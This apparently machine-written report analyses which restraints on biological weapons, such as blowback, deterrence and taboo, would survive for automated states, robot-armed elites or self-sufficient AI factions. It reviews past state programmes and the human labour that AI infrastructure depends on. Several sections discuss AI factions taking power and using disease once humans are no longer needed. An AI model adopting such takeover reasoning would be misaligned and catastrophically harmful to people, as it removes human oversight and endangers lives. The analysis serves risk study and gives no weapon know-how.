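# Biological weapons in conflicts between powers that do not depend on living things

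## What does it mean for a power not to depend on living things?

A pandemic weakens a country run by people because it removes workers from every part of it at once. Nurses, soldiers, lorry drivers and grid engineers fall ill in the same weeks, others stay home to avoid infection or look after relatives, and each shortage makes the next one worse. In a country where robots staff the factories, software does the administration and drones do the fighting, the same disease might kill the same share of residents. But the factories would keep producing, and the army would be about as strong at the end of the pandemic as at the start.

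Biological weapons use disease for military purposes, and strategists have so far considered them in conflicts between countries of people. Several of a state's strongest reasons to avoid them depend on the fact that its own citizens can catch what it releases. If one or both sides came to depend on machines rather than people, only some of those reasons would still apply. Working out which ones takes care, because "not depending on living things" can mean that a power does not need people, but can also wrongly suggest that it does not care what happens to them.

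In this report, a power is machine-based if its economy, armed force and decision-making run mainly on machines. It could be a state, a company or a group of AI systems.

### Disease as a weapon

UNODA's *What are biological weapons*, an introductory page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines biological weapons as those that spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants. Toxins are poisons of the kind living things make, and they do not multiply. Animals and plants belong in the definition because an attacker can do a population great harm through its food supply without infecting anyone. Past state programmes worked on foot-and-mouth disease, which strikes livestock, and rice blast, a fungal disease of rice, as well as anthrax and smallpox.

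Only some biological agents spread from one victim to the next. A fact sheet by the National Academies (2004) and the US Department of Homeland Security lists smallpox and Ebola as contagious in people, and foot-and-mouth disease as contagious in animals. Anthrax and botulinum toxin can kill the people exposed to them, but those people do not infect others. The fact sheet distinguishes two terms that are often confused, using "infectious" for how few particles it takes to infect one person and "contagious" for spread between people. Tularaemia and Q fever are highly infectious but not contagious.

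Contagion makes a weapon hard to confine because the attacker chooses, at most, the first cases. After that, the disease spreads wherever its hosts go. If each case infects two others on average, ten rounds of infection turn one case into about a thousand, and the people infected in later rounds may never have been near the attack. If each case infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. Which happens depends on how people live, travel and protect themselves, which no attacker controls. The National Academies note that infected travellers can carry a contagious disease a long way, and UNODA's *Biological weapons* concludes that national borders would not contain it.

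Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, proposed replacing nuclear weapons with non-contagious biological ones, which he argued could threaten large populations without risking a nuclear winter or a pandemic. Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biodefence, rejected the proposal in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2015), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They disagreed least over the premise that a state of people can already use a non-contagious agent at a distance with little danger to its own population. So a move from people to machines changes little for anthrax, but a great deal for contagious disease, which has threatened everyone, including the attacker.

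### Deterrence, blowback and attribution

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that the harm it would suffer outweighs what it would gain. In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the political scientist Yelena Biberman cites the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who argued in 1960 that a state must convince its adversary that it is ready and willing to absorb a first strike and then hit back. The state may retaliate in kind, answering disease with disease, or it may hit something else, such as power stations or data centres, which is called cross-domain retaliation. Koblentz doubted that biological weapons could ever be good deterrents, because their effects are uncertain, the other side can defend itself with vaccines and masks, and a state has to keep its programme secret even though a deterrent threat must be made public. A machine-based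 power would be an extreme case of his second point, since its working parts would need no vaccine.

Blowback is the harm that a biological weapon does to the side that released it. Biberman writes that experts have long thought these weapons more likely to hurt their users than their targets. Governments reason the same way in public. In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine aimed to spread dangerous pathogens through migratory birds, bats and other animals. The US State Department called this absurd, arguing that nobody could control the birds' migration to keep Russia's neighbours out of danger. This is a good defence for a country with people and allies to lose, but it would be much weaker for a power that had neither.

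Attribution means establishing who released a pathogen with enough confidence to act on the answer. Investigators must first show that anyone released it. UNODA points out that nature, a laboratory accident, sabotage and war can all produce the same suspicious outbreak, and that the twentieth century saw false accusations as well as real attacks. A nuclear explosion is immediately obvious, but Biberman argues that an engineered disease might circulate for some time before anyone noticed it, and that its origin might never be discovered. The more an attacker expects to remain unknown, the less a threat of retaliation deters it, whatever the two sides are made of.

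### Three kinds of machine-based power

The most familiar kind would be a human-led state with an automated economy and army. People would still govern it and live in it, and it would presumably exist for their sake, but it could lose much of its workforce to illness and continue to function. China has adopted a policy that moves some way in this direction. Its Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 puts robotics at the centre of industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), and its factories already use around 2 million industrial robots. The plan is about economic growth, and nothing in it implies an interest in doing without people.

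A company or a small elite with robots would be a less familiar kind of power. Rulers have always needed other people to farm, manufacture and fight for them, and those people could refuse. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses how advanced AI might remove that need. Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, describes several routes to power, including "self-built hard power", in which a private group develops its own AI-controlled armed forces. Such a power might have a living population of a few dozen people, who would be far easier to shelter from an epidemic than a nation and might have little attachment to anyone outside the group.

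The last kind of power is a faction of AI systems acting for itself, with no human in charge. Ajeya Cotra gives the clearest standard for when such a faction would no longer need people, in a January 2026 piece for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits on the future of AI. She defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it has enough physical infrastructure to keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. That infrastructure includes chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. An AI faction could hold a great deal of power well before it met this standard.

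None of the three exists today. Automation is widespread, but people are involved throughout it. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and more than 600,000 new installations. Suppliers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, mostly for uses such as transport and logistics. The world average is still only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or one robot to about 66 people. Singapore, second in the federation's ranking, has 873, or one robot to more than eleven people.

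Robot counts are a crude measure of how much a power depends on people. A country could automate nearly all of its jobs and still come to a halt without the people who repair its transformers. A power is only as independent of people as its least automated essential job, and many essential jobs involve working by hand with tools in awkward places. Humanoid robots might one day do these jobs and are moving from prototypes into real workplaces, but the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says their success depends on meeting industrial requirements for speed, energy use and maintenance cost.

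Software has advanced faster, though unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found in February that leading AI systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. An AI system would need both skills to run a power grid without human help. Newer models may well have narrowed these gaps, but better models alone would not end a power's dependence on living things. Cotra observes that AI systems might be able to run the whole industrial chain but still rely on people to maintain the power plants. If those people died, the systems might not be able to build robots to replace them in time. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, but says that today's systems clearly lack what it would take.

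### Need and concern

A power depends on living things if it needs living people or ecosystems to keep functioning. It has concern for them if it values them for their own sake, whether or not it needs them. An AI system need not feel anything to value people in this sense, as long as it reliably gives weight to their survival when it chooses what to do. A power can have both dependence and concern, only one of them, or neither, and each combination leaves different restraints on the use of disease.

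| The power | Example | Status | Restraint on biological attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people and values them | Today's states, roughly | Observed | Blowback would cost it both its workforce and its citizens |
| Values people but does not need them | A human-led state with an automated economy and army | Conjecture | Concern: blowback would kill people it wants to protect |
| Needs people but does not value them | An AI faction in control that still relies on human labour | Conjecture | Dependence: it must keep alive the people whose work it uses |
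| Neither needs nor values people | A self-sufficient AI faction indifferent to life | Conjecture | None of its own; only what others can threaten or offer |

Today's states are marked "roughly" because, although all of them need people, they differ in how much they value them. Most governments value their own citizens well above anybody else's, and some have treated large numbers of their own as expendable. A state may therefore hold back from using a contagious disease because it would spread to its own people, but feel much less restraint about an agent that would stay abroad.

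An automated state that values its people is still restrained by concern for them, and in principle this restraint need not be weaker than the kind that comes from dependence. A government that would be horrified to lose a million citizens would be just as horrified if robots could do their jobs. Its concern also gives it a stake in the living things its people need. The state does not need farmers' labour, but its citizens eat, so a disease of wheat or cattle remains a serious threat. An enemy can exploit this concern by threatening the state's people and demanding concessions for leaving them alone. If that enemy has no population of its own, the state cannot make the same threat in return.

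A power that needs people but does not value them still has a reason to keep some of them alive. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. She also points out that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. This dependence rules out a pandemic that nobody survives, but it gives much less protection to people whose work the power does not need, and it protects the rest only until robots can replace them. A contagious disease is still a bad weapon for such a power, because it can infect technicians the power needs as easily as anyone else.

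A power that neither needs living things nor cares about them has nothing to fear from blowback. Only something external could restrain it, such as an opponent able to damage its machines or a bargain whose benefits it would lose by breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, is an agreement among states, so an AI faction would not be a party to it. The small elite with robots sits close to this corner of the table. It values the lives of its few members very highly, but if it believed it could keep them safe, it might treat everybody else much as an indifferent machine would.

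These cases are extremes, and real powers would fall somewhere between them and shift over time. A state could automate over twenty years and pass from needing its people to merely valuing them without anyone deciding that it should. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining humans are. That uncertainty could be dangerous, because a power is restrained by its belief about whether it needs people, and the belief may be wrong. A faction that overestimated its self-sufficiency might release a disease that killed people it still needed, and so destroy itself as well.

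## Why have states made biological weapons and seldom used them?

Only about two dozen countries have organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, according to the survey *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025). Only Japan has used the weapons on a large scale. Most programmes employed fewer than a hundred people and never produced an effective weapon.

Every state in this record had people who could fall ill, so the record cannot show how a power without such people would behave, but it shows which reasons for restraint influenced governments that had the weapons. Some of those reasons have nothing to do with illness.

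### Japan in China

The Japanese army worked on biological weapons from the early 1930s until 1945 and used them against Chinese soldiers and civilians. Its best-known unit, Unit 731, experimented on prisoners in Manchuria. Some estimates put the deaths there as high as 3,000, according to *Japan*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. The army also released plague on the cities of Ningbo and Changde, and cholera and typhoid elsewhere.

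Estimates of how many Chinese people these attacks killed differ by more than a factor of ten. FAS gives a range from tens of thousands to perhaps 200,000. The historian Sheldon Harris estimated at least 250,000 civilian deaths, according to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Germ Warfare Attacks*. Daniel Barenblatt, who wrote a book on the programme, told an interviewer that the total could be over 700,000 or even a million (Taipei Times, 2004). War, flight and ordinary epidemics killed people in the same places, so any estimate depends on guessing how many of the dead would have died anyway. Even the lowest figure is far above the toll of any other known biological attack.

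In 1942 the Japanese army seems to have infected its own men while fighting in the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi. According to Akarinohon's *Zhejiang Jiangxi Campaign*, an unsigned online article, the army spread several diseases there, and some of its soldiers then advanced by mistake into an area it had contaminated. About 10,000 reportedly fell ill and more than 1,700 died.

These numbers are weak evidence. Soldiers on campaign in the 1940s often caught cholera and dysentery without any deliberate release, and the article does not separate those cases from the ones the army caused. It also describes the army contaminating the area as it withdrew, which is hard to reconcile with troops advancing into it unless there was more than one release. Japanese soldiers plausibly caught diseases their own side had spread, but the figure of 1,700 is not reliable enough to treat as a measurement.

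If the story is broadly right, Japan suffered blowback from its attacks, but the prospect of blowback had not stopped it from attacking. The attacks endangered soldiers in the field and Chinese civilians, while the Japanese public was across the sea.

### The United States and Nixon's decision

The Allies set up their programmes in the Second World War so they could respond to a German biological attack. Cross and Carus doubt that fear of Germany fully explains the American programme. Scientific advisers saw disease as a possible new form of warfare, and officials used poorly sourced reports of German activity to justify work that already had powerful supporters. Germany's programme was less advanced than the Allies believed. Hitler had forbidden offensive work, although the SS pursued it anyway. The American programme continued after the war, and the United States and the Soviet Union became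 the only two countries known to have developed the means for large-scale biological attack.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Biberman, in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, quotes his public explanation that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". She writes that he also acted because he thought the weapons had little value on the battlefield and made unreliable deterrents, and because he hoped that giving them up would quieten criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam, which he meant to keep using.

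Another of the government's motives was almost the opposite. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, writes that American officials had concluded that biological weapons were destructive and that many other countries could acquire them. The United States could already devastate an enemy with nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheaper means of mass killing, and it had a good deal to lose if poorer states followed its example. But a power with no people who could fall ill would have much less reason to care who else had the weapons.

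The renunciation was genuine but incomplete. In 1975 a congressional investigation revealed that scientists at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stockpile of toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed. Koblentz attributes this to secrecy so strict that nobody outside the agency oversaw the destruction.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Cross and Carus call it an anomaly, but it is also the hardest case for any theory of restraint to explain, because the Soviet Union built the weapons even though most of the supposed restraints applied to it.

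Koblentz notes that Soviet leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons programme soon after Nixon gave up the American one. They had begun new work in the 1920s, after the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, and did so again in the 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention banned possession too. He suggests that the treaties may even have encouraged the Soviet and Japanese programmes. That is possible, since a ban signals that a weapon is worth fearing, and a state that cheats gains more when its rivals comply.

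In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), concluded that the anthrax had escaped from a military facility in the city. It killed people who lived and worked nearby but did not start an epidemic, because anthrax does not spread from person to person. The Soviet biological weapons programme was still running eleven years later, so killing some of its own citizens was not enough to make the state give up the weapons. Because the release was an accident, it is weak evidence of whether Soviet leaders would have risked using them.

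Accidents of this kind still worry some experts more than attacks do. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to COVID-19 under President Biden, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* that his greatest concern was an accidental release from a deliberate programme.

Soviet leaders did not fully control their biological weapons programme. In May 1990 President Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree ordering a halt to research, development and testing at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed and produced the weapons. Koblentz recounts that its head, General Yury Kalinin, had inserted a loophole that let funding continue, and that he then withheld the decree from the directors of his institutes. Most theories of restraint describe what a government would choose, but the people running Biopreparat had their own interests and could ignore the government's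 choice.

The Soviet Union's plans for the weapons remain unclear. Koblentz describes doctrines for attacking cities and farmland, and quotes John Steinbruner, a scholar of international security, who speculated that Soviet planners hoped to weaken Western Europe's cities before an invasion. Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet military ever had a doctrine for using them on the battlefield, because the evidence of Soviet doctrine is so thin.

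### Which states are suspected today

In its annual arms control report of April 2025, as summarised by Cross and Carus, the US State Department reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to research and develop agents for offensive purposes, and that some of China's activities raised concerns about compliance with the Convention. The department was most definite about North Korea, which it assessed as having a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and a capability going back at least to the 1960s, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It also reported that China's military had continued research in 2024 on biological agents and toxins with possible military uses, partly with the help of artificial intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2025).

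In a newer assessment, published in March 2026, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies wrote that the threat from chemical and biological warfare capabilities continues to grow (ODNI, 2026). Axios quotes its judgement that Russia, China and North Korea probably still have the knowledge and ability to make and use traditional agents. That does not necessarily mean they have current programmes. The 2025 finding on Iran predates the 2026 American and Israeli military campaign against the country, so it may be out of date.

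All these judgements come from one government and mostly concern its rivals, and intelligence on biological weapons has a poor record. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme and did not know how large Japan's was, and that American agencies later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. Outside observers also have little evidence. *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) describes a construction boom at more than two dozen former Soviet biological and chemical weapons institutes after 2012, when Vladimir Putin predicted new weapons based partly on "genetic" science. The construction raises questions, but it could be for civilian research.

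Experts disagree on whether the number of programmes has risen or fallen. Koblentz, using a US government count, wrote that the number of suspected states had grown from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. Cross and Carus put the peak at ten, in the late 1970s, and believe the number is now at an all-time low. Much of the difference is probably because Koblentz's figures include suspected programmes, while Cross and Carus count those they judge to be real.

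A low number would not mean the danger is small. In *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, Mauroni and Cross (2025) warn that new biotechnology and China's approach to war have changed the threat, while American defence planning is still based on a twentieth-century picture of it. Cross also has doubts about an arms race, which he considers consistent with this warning. He and Carus expect secret assassination, sabotage and economic damage rather than open attacks over large areas.

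### Rival explanations of restraint

Motives are hard to establish because governments kept these programmes secret and the literature is thin. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says there is limited rigorous work on how to make biological weapons unattractive to states, compared with the scholarship on nuclear deterrence.

Cross and Carus favour the explanation that the weapons are not much use. Their effects take days to appear and depend on the weather. They can also infect the attacker's own troops and contaminate ground the attacker wants to occupy. The scientists who promoted the programmes often had only a vague idea of what an army would do with the results, and in some programmes people started looking for a military purpose after the work had begun.

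Cross and Carus risk arguing in a circle, because they infer that the weapons lack utility partly from how seldom states have used them, and then explain the rare use by the lack of utility. States would also seldom have used the weapons if generals had valued them highly but feared the consequences. Koblentz calls the idea that biological weapons lack military utility a myth. He argues that delay and uncertain weather matter a great deal in a fast-moving battle, but much less in an attack on an enemy's rear areas, cities or farms. The Soviet programme supports him to some extent, because a state does not usually spend decades on something it considers worthless. But Kalinin's conduct suggests that a large programme can keep itself going whether or not anyone has a use for it.

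The risk of blowback appears to have discouraged states from using biological weapons more than from possessing them. Several states worked on contagious diseases that their own citizens could catch, but only Japan is known to have released one on a large scale. Koblentz notes that a state can reduce the risk to its soldiers by vaccinating them or by choosing a disease that does not spread between people. Protecting a whole country from a pandemic is much harder. Cross and Carus think that COVID-19 made this clearer to governments, and that releasing a pandemic agent would now benefit nobody, except perhaps an apocalyptic group. Their judgement assumes that every state has people to lose, so a self-sufficient AI faction indifferent to life, if one ever existed, would be another exception.

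The United States, Britain and France gave up biological weapons, and their reliance on nuclear weapons to deter attack explains those decisions well. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme despite having an enormous nuclear arsenal, and the State Department's findings suggest that Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, want biological ones too. A better deterrent removes one reason to make biological weapons, but a state may still want them for sabotage or to supplement its other forces.

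In a 2002 article, the political scientist Susan Martin accepted that biological weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield, but argued that they could serve as a strategic deterrent, even for small states that could not build nuclear weapons. She reasoned that the effects of a biological counterattack would be uncertain, but the possible destruction was so great that even a small chance of it should deter an attack on a state's vital interests. If she was right, biological weapons could go unused because they worked as deterrents, and their spread might make states more cautious.

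Koblentz supported his objection that secrecy undermines a deterrent with two cases. In the late 1960s North Korea behaved aggressively, reportedly because its leaders believed their new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. In 1991 Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, which commanders could fire if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and Israel learned of this policy only in 1995.

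The evidence so far favors Koblentz's side of this argument. Martin's theory implies that states would want their enemies to know what they had, as nuclear powers do, but according to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt have ever publicly disclosed a biological capability while they still had it. Governments keep quiet partly to avoid condemnation and partly to preserve surprise.

Fear of retaliation may still have restrained some of the states that had the weapons. Japan used disease against a country that could not retaliate with biological weapons, and Cross and Carus report that Rhodesia and South Africa later used biological agents covertly against guerrillas, who also could not. Iraq, facing opponents with nuclear weapons, did not fire its biological warheads in 1991. These few cases fit the idea that states hold back when the other side can hurt them badly with any kind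 of weapon, but they do not prove it.

Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked, and a victim may not even notice the attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and Koblentz notes that the attacks went undetected until its leaders stood trial years later. The cult had mistakenly used harmless versions of the agents, so nobody was hurt, which surely helped to hide the attacks.

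Michelle Bentley, a scholar of international relations, gives more weight to moral revulsion and argues that a taboo explains why states have shown so little interest in these weapons. Cross and Carus disagree, arguing that governments readily sign treaties banning weapons they consider useless. They add that the number of programmes has not risen, although the norm has come under more strain in recent years. The Soviet case counts against Bentley's argument, because the Soviet Union publicly accepted the ban and then broke it on an enormous scale.

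Yet the secrecy suggests that the taboo has some force. Koblentz wrote in Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* (2009) that nobody has ever used biological weapons openly on the battlefield. The wish for surprise explains some of this, but governments also hid programmes that were years away from any possible use, and Cross and Carus accept that they did so partly for fear of the political consequences. Revulsion and law seem to have made the weapons politically riskier to possess and led states to work on them in secret, without stopping those that wanted them badly enough.

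No single explanation fits every case. The availability of nuclear weapons and doubts about the usefulness of biological ones probably explain most decisions not to build an arsenal. States that did build one more likely refrained from using it because they feared blowback and retaliation. Automation would change these fears more than the other reasons.

### Which restraints need a vulnerable population?

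The last column of the table indicates whether each restraint would still apply if the attacker had no people who could fall ill. These entries are conjecture, since no such power has existed. The entry for unreliability is the least clear-cut. Delayed effects and bad weather would hinder a machine-based attacker as much as any other, but the danger to its own troops would disappear, and robots could occupy contaminated ground.

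| Restraint | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Does it need the attacker to have a vulnerable population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowback | Only Japan is known to have released contagious disease on a large scale | Japan attacked despite the risk to its troops; the Soviet programme survived Sverdlovsk | Yes |
| Retaliation in kind | Japan attacked a country that could not answer with disease | Secret arsenals in North Korea and Iraq could not deter enemies who did not know of them | Yes |
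| Fear that rivals will copy the weapon | Part of the reasoning behind Nixon's decision | The Soviet Union expanded its programme anyway | Yes |
| Unreliability in battle | Nixon saw little tactical value; evidence of Soviet battlefield doctrine is thin | Decades of Soviet investment | No, though the risk to its own troops would disappear |
| Nuclear weapons as a better deterrent | The United States, Britain and France relied on them instead | The Soviet Union built both; North Korea is suspected of doing so | No |
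| Cross-domain retaliation | Iraq did not fire its biological warheads in 1991 | Iraq may have had other reasons | No, but it needs something else that an enemy can destroy |
| Attribution | States that used the weapons covertly took care to hide it | Aum Shinrikyo's attacks went undetected for years | No |
| Moral revulsion | Governments hide their programmes partly for fear of condemnation | Japan's attacks; the Soviet programme | It depends on concern: the attacker must value the people it would harm |
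| Law | Breaking a treaty carries a political cost | The Soviet programme grew after the 1972 ban | No, but the attacker must care how other powers treat it |

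## Would a machine-based power be beyond the reach of disease?

An attacker can ignore blowback only if nobody's illness would weaken it. No AI system is in that position today. Technicians repair the servers it runs on, engineers operate the grid that powers them, and workers in chip factories and mines supply the replacements. An epidemic could hurt an AI system through any of these people, but at very different speeds. A data centre that loses electricity stops as soon as its backup fuel runs out, while one that stops receiving new chips could run for years on the chips it has.

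### The people who keep AI running

AI hardware often fails. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a training run at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. On 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Normally one broken processor halts the whole run, and restarting at that scale takes ten minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for useful work. They raised this to 80% by splitting the processors into groups, so that the other groups can keep working while one restarts.

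Software now handles many of these failures by finding the faulty server, removing it from the run and bringing in a spare. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of around 2,000 AI chips where the share of hardware failures that software resolved by itself rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. But the software only got the run going again. The broken machines still needed repair, and the wait depended mainly on when outside firms could service the chips.

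Some faults clear with a restart, though estimates of how many vary widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in training runs, separates these faults from those that need a reset, a repair or a new part. It cites 19 large runs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 23% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where restarting fixed 73%.

A data centre without technicians would probably deteriorate for a long time before it stopped working. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that found hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently removed a server and nobody replaced it, the data centre would lose between a fifth and almost half of its servers in a year. The actual loss could be smaller, since some servers would recover after a restart, or larger, since a failed cooling system or transformer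 could stop all of them at once.

Robots have begun to do a little of this work. Meta is testing machines that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). One employee estimated that a cable-swapping robot could do up to 80% of some technicians' work, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*. But the technology site tbreak reports that people still supervise the more delicate jobs, and that the camera on one inspection robot cannot distinguish a red indicator light from a green one. Techstrong IT reports that Meta considers robots unsuitable for now for the extensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need.

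### What COVID-19 did to these workers

The grid depends on a few people whom nobody could quickly replace. In March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid, asked for volunteers to live at work. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 37 people moved into trailers at its two control centres on 23 March and stayed for eight weeks, with one centre working the day shift and the other the night shift. Most were grid operators, and the others managed them, looked after the buildings or cooked. Everyone tested negative before moving in, and visiting families had to stay outside the gates.

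According to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*, only seven of the volunteers were on duty at any time, for a state of nearly 20 million people. Northey and Iaconangelo (2020) reported that local utilities would have helped to run the grid if both crews had caught the virus. Another American grid operator, PJM, went further in its *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus*, which suggested considering a separate "dirty" control room for operators who had tested positive but had no symptoms.

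New York kept its electricity, but under fairly easy conditions. Lockdown had reduced demand for power, and the crews relied on people outside for food, supplies and COVID tests. The crews only directed the grid, while other people maintained the lines and power plants. The 200 employees whom the utility National Grid housed at work for 30 days at a time were also control-centre staff, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. COVID-19 also killed only a small fraction of the working-age adults who caught it. A much deadlier disease would have given the people delivering food good reason to stay at home.

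Data centres did better during the COVID-19 pandemic than their managers expected. Lawrence (2021), in *The pandemic's impact on digital infrastructure*, surveyed operators for the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. Managers had split their staff into teams that never met and had repeatedly postponed maintenance. Yet only about 4% of operators recorded an outage related to COVID-19 in the year to April 2021. Lawrence thinks this was partly because many businesses were doing less, and partly because outages often begin during maintenance and upgrades, which operators had put off. Machines may well break down less during a few months without maintenance, but wear that it would have caught continues to build up.

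More of the problems came from outside the data centres. In the same survey, 79% of operators reported delays in getting parts or materials, and nearly half called the disruption moderate or major. Travel restrictions kept workers or visitors away from 68% of sites at some point. Most data centres had no second or local source for their components, and some components, such as microchips, came from only one or two regions.

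If chip workers stayed at home for a month, their factories could probably catch up afterwards. It would be much worse if many of them died. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know how to keep particular machines working, and much of what they know has never been written down.

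### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need none of these workers. Its robots would do every job in the chain, from repairing power plants to mining the quartz for new chips. She considers such a population more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might exist within five. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI systems could probably carry on for centuries.

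Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, which is improving quickly. Lee is more worried about their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

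Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is closer to Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude tools, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to too. Companies can also change the work to suit the robot. SoftBank has designed a server rack without cables so that robots can install and swap servers, according to Robotics & Automation News' *SoftBank develops 'robot-friendly' server rack to enable automation at data centers*. So hands may matter less in new factories than in the old buildings, tunnels and substations that a power would inherit from people.

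Lee's argument about repair is stronger. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. An employer with a working supply chain can tolerate some of this by sending the robot back to its maker, but a self-sufficient AI would have to do all the repairs itself. Its robots would need to last long enough, on average, to repair or replace one another and still have time for their other work. Otherwise their numbers would shrink until the system failed.

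They also disagree about how quickly robots could multiply. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still are not. Cotra expects AI to speed this up. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI systems would probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two might be making more of themselves without people. Binder calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, but he assumes that AI can already do the work.

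Cotra has two replies to Lee's worry about tacit knowledge. The first is that companies will want to train AI systems on what Taiwanese chip workers know, because chips are scarce and more factories would be very profitable. The second is that the systems may learn well enough to work out an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Her first reply seems convincing for chip factories, but less so for the thousands of small suppliers behind them, where nobody has as much to gain from automating.

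The evidence so far does not settle who is right. In a later Planned Obsolescence article, Cotra says that removing people from any major part of the economy has always cut its output to zero, so there is no precedent. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95–99% of a job while a person does the rest. Meta's trials look like an early version of this, but Cotra would expect such trials too. According to the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), speakers at Davos in 2026 agreed that the core technical groundwork for robotics was largely complete, but thought robots still had to move from isolated industrial zones into everyday life. Repairing an old substation is probably more like working in everyday settings than in an isolated industrial zone.

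A machine-based power could become very strong even if Lee is right about the last few jobs. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Such an economy might easily outproduce every rival, but it would stop if a disease killed the people doing the remaining tasks.

### How few people would be enough?

A power could be nearly immune to disease long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra asks Lee to consider an AI population that depends on only a thousand people, who do unskilled physical work while wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee agrees that AI could direct workers this way a decade or more before it could do without them, but he thinks a thousand is far too few.

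Lee first estimates that tens of millions of people would still be necessary after much more automation, though he later says he does not know the exact number. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and people have to be in the right places, such as at a mine in Chile if the power needs that mine. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, about as many as in Lee's first estimate. She would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

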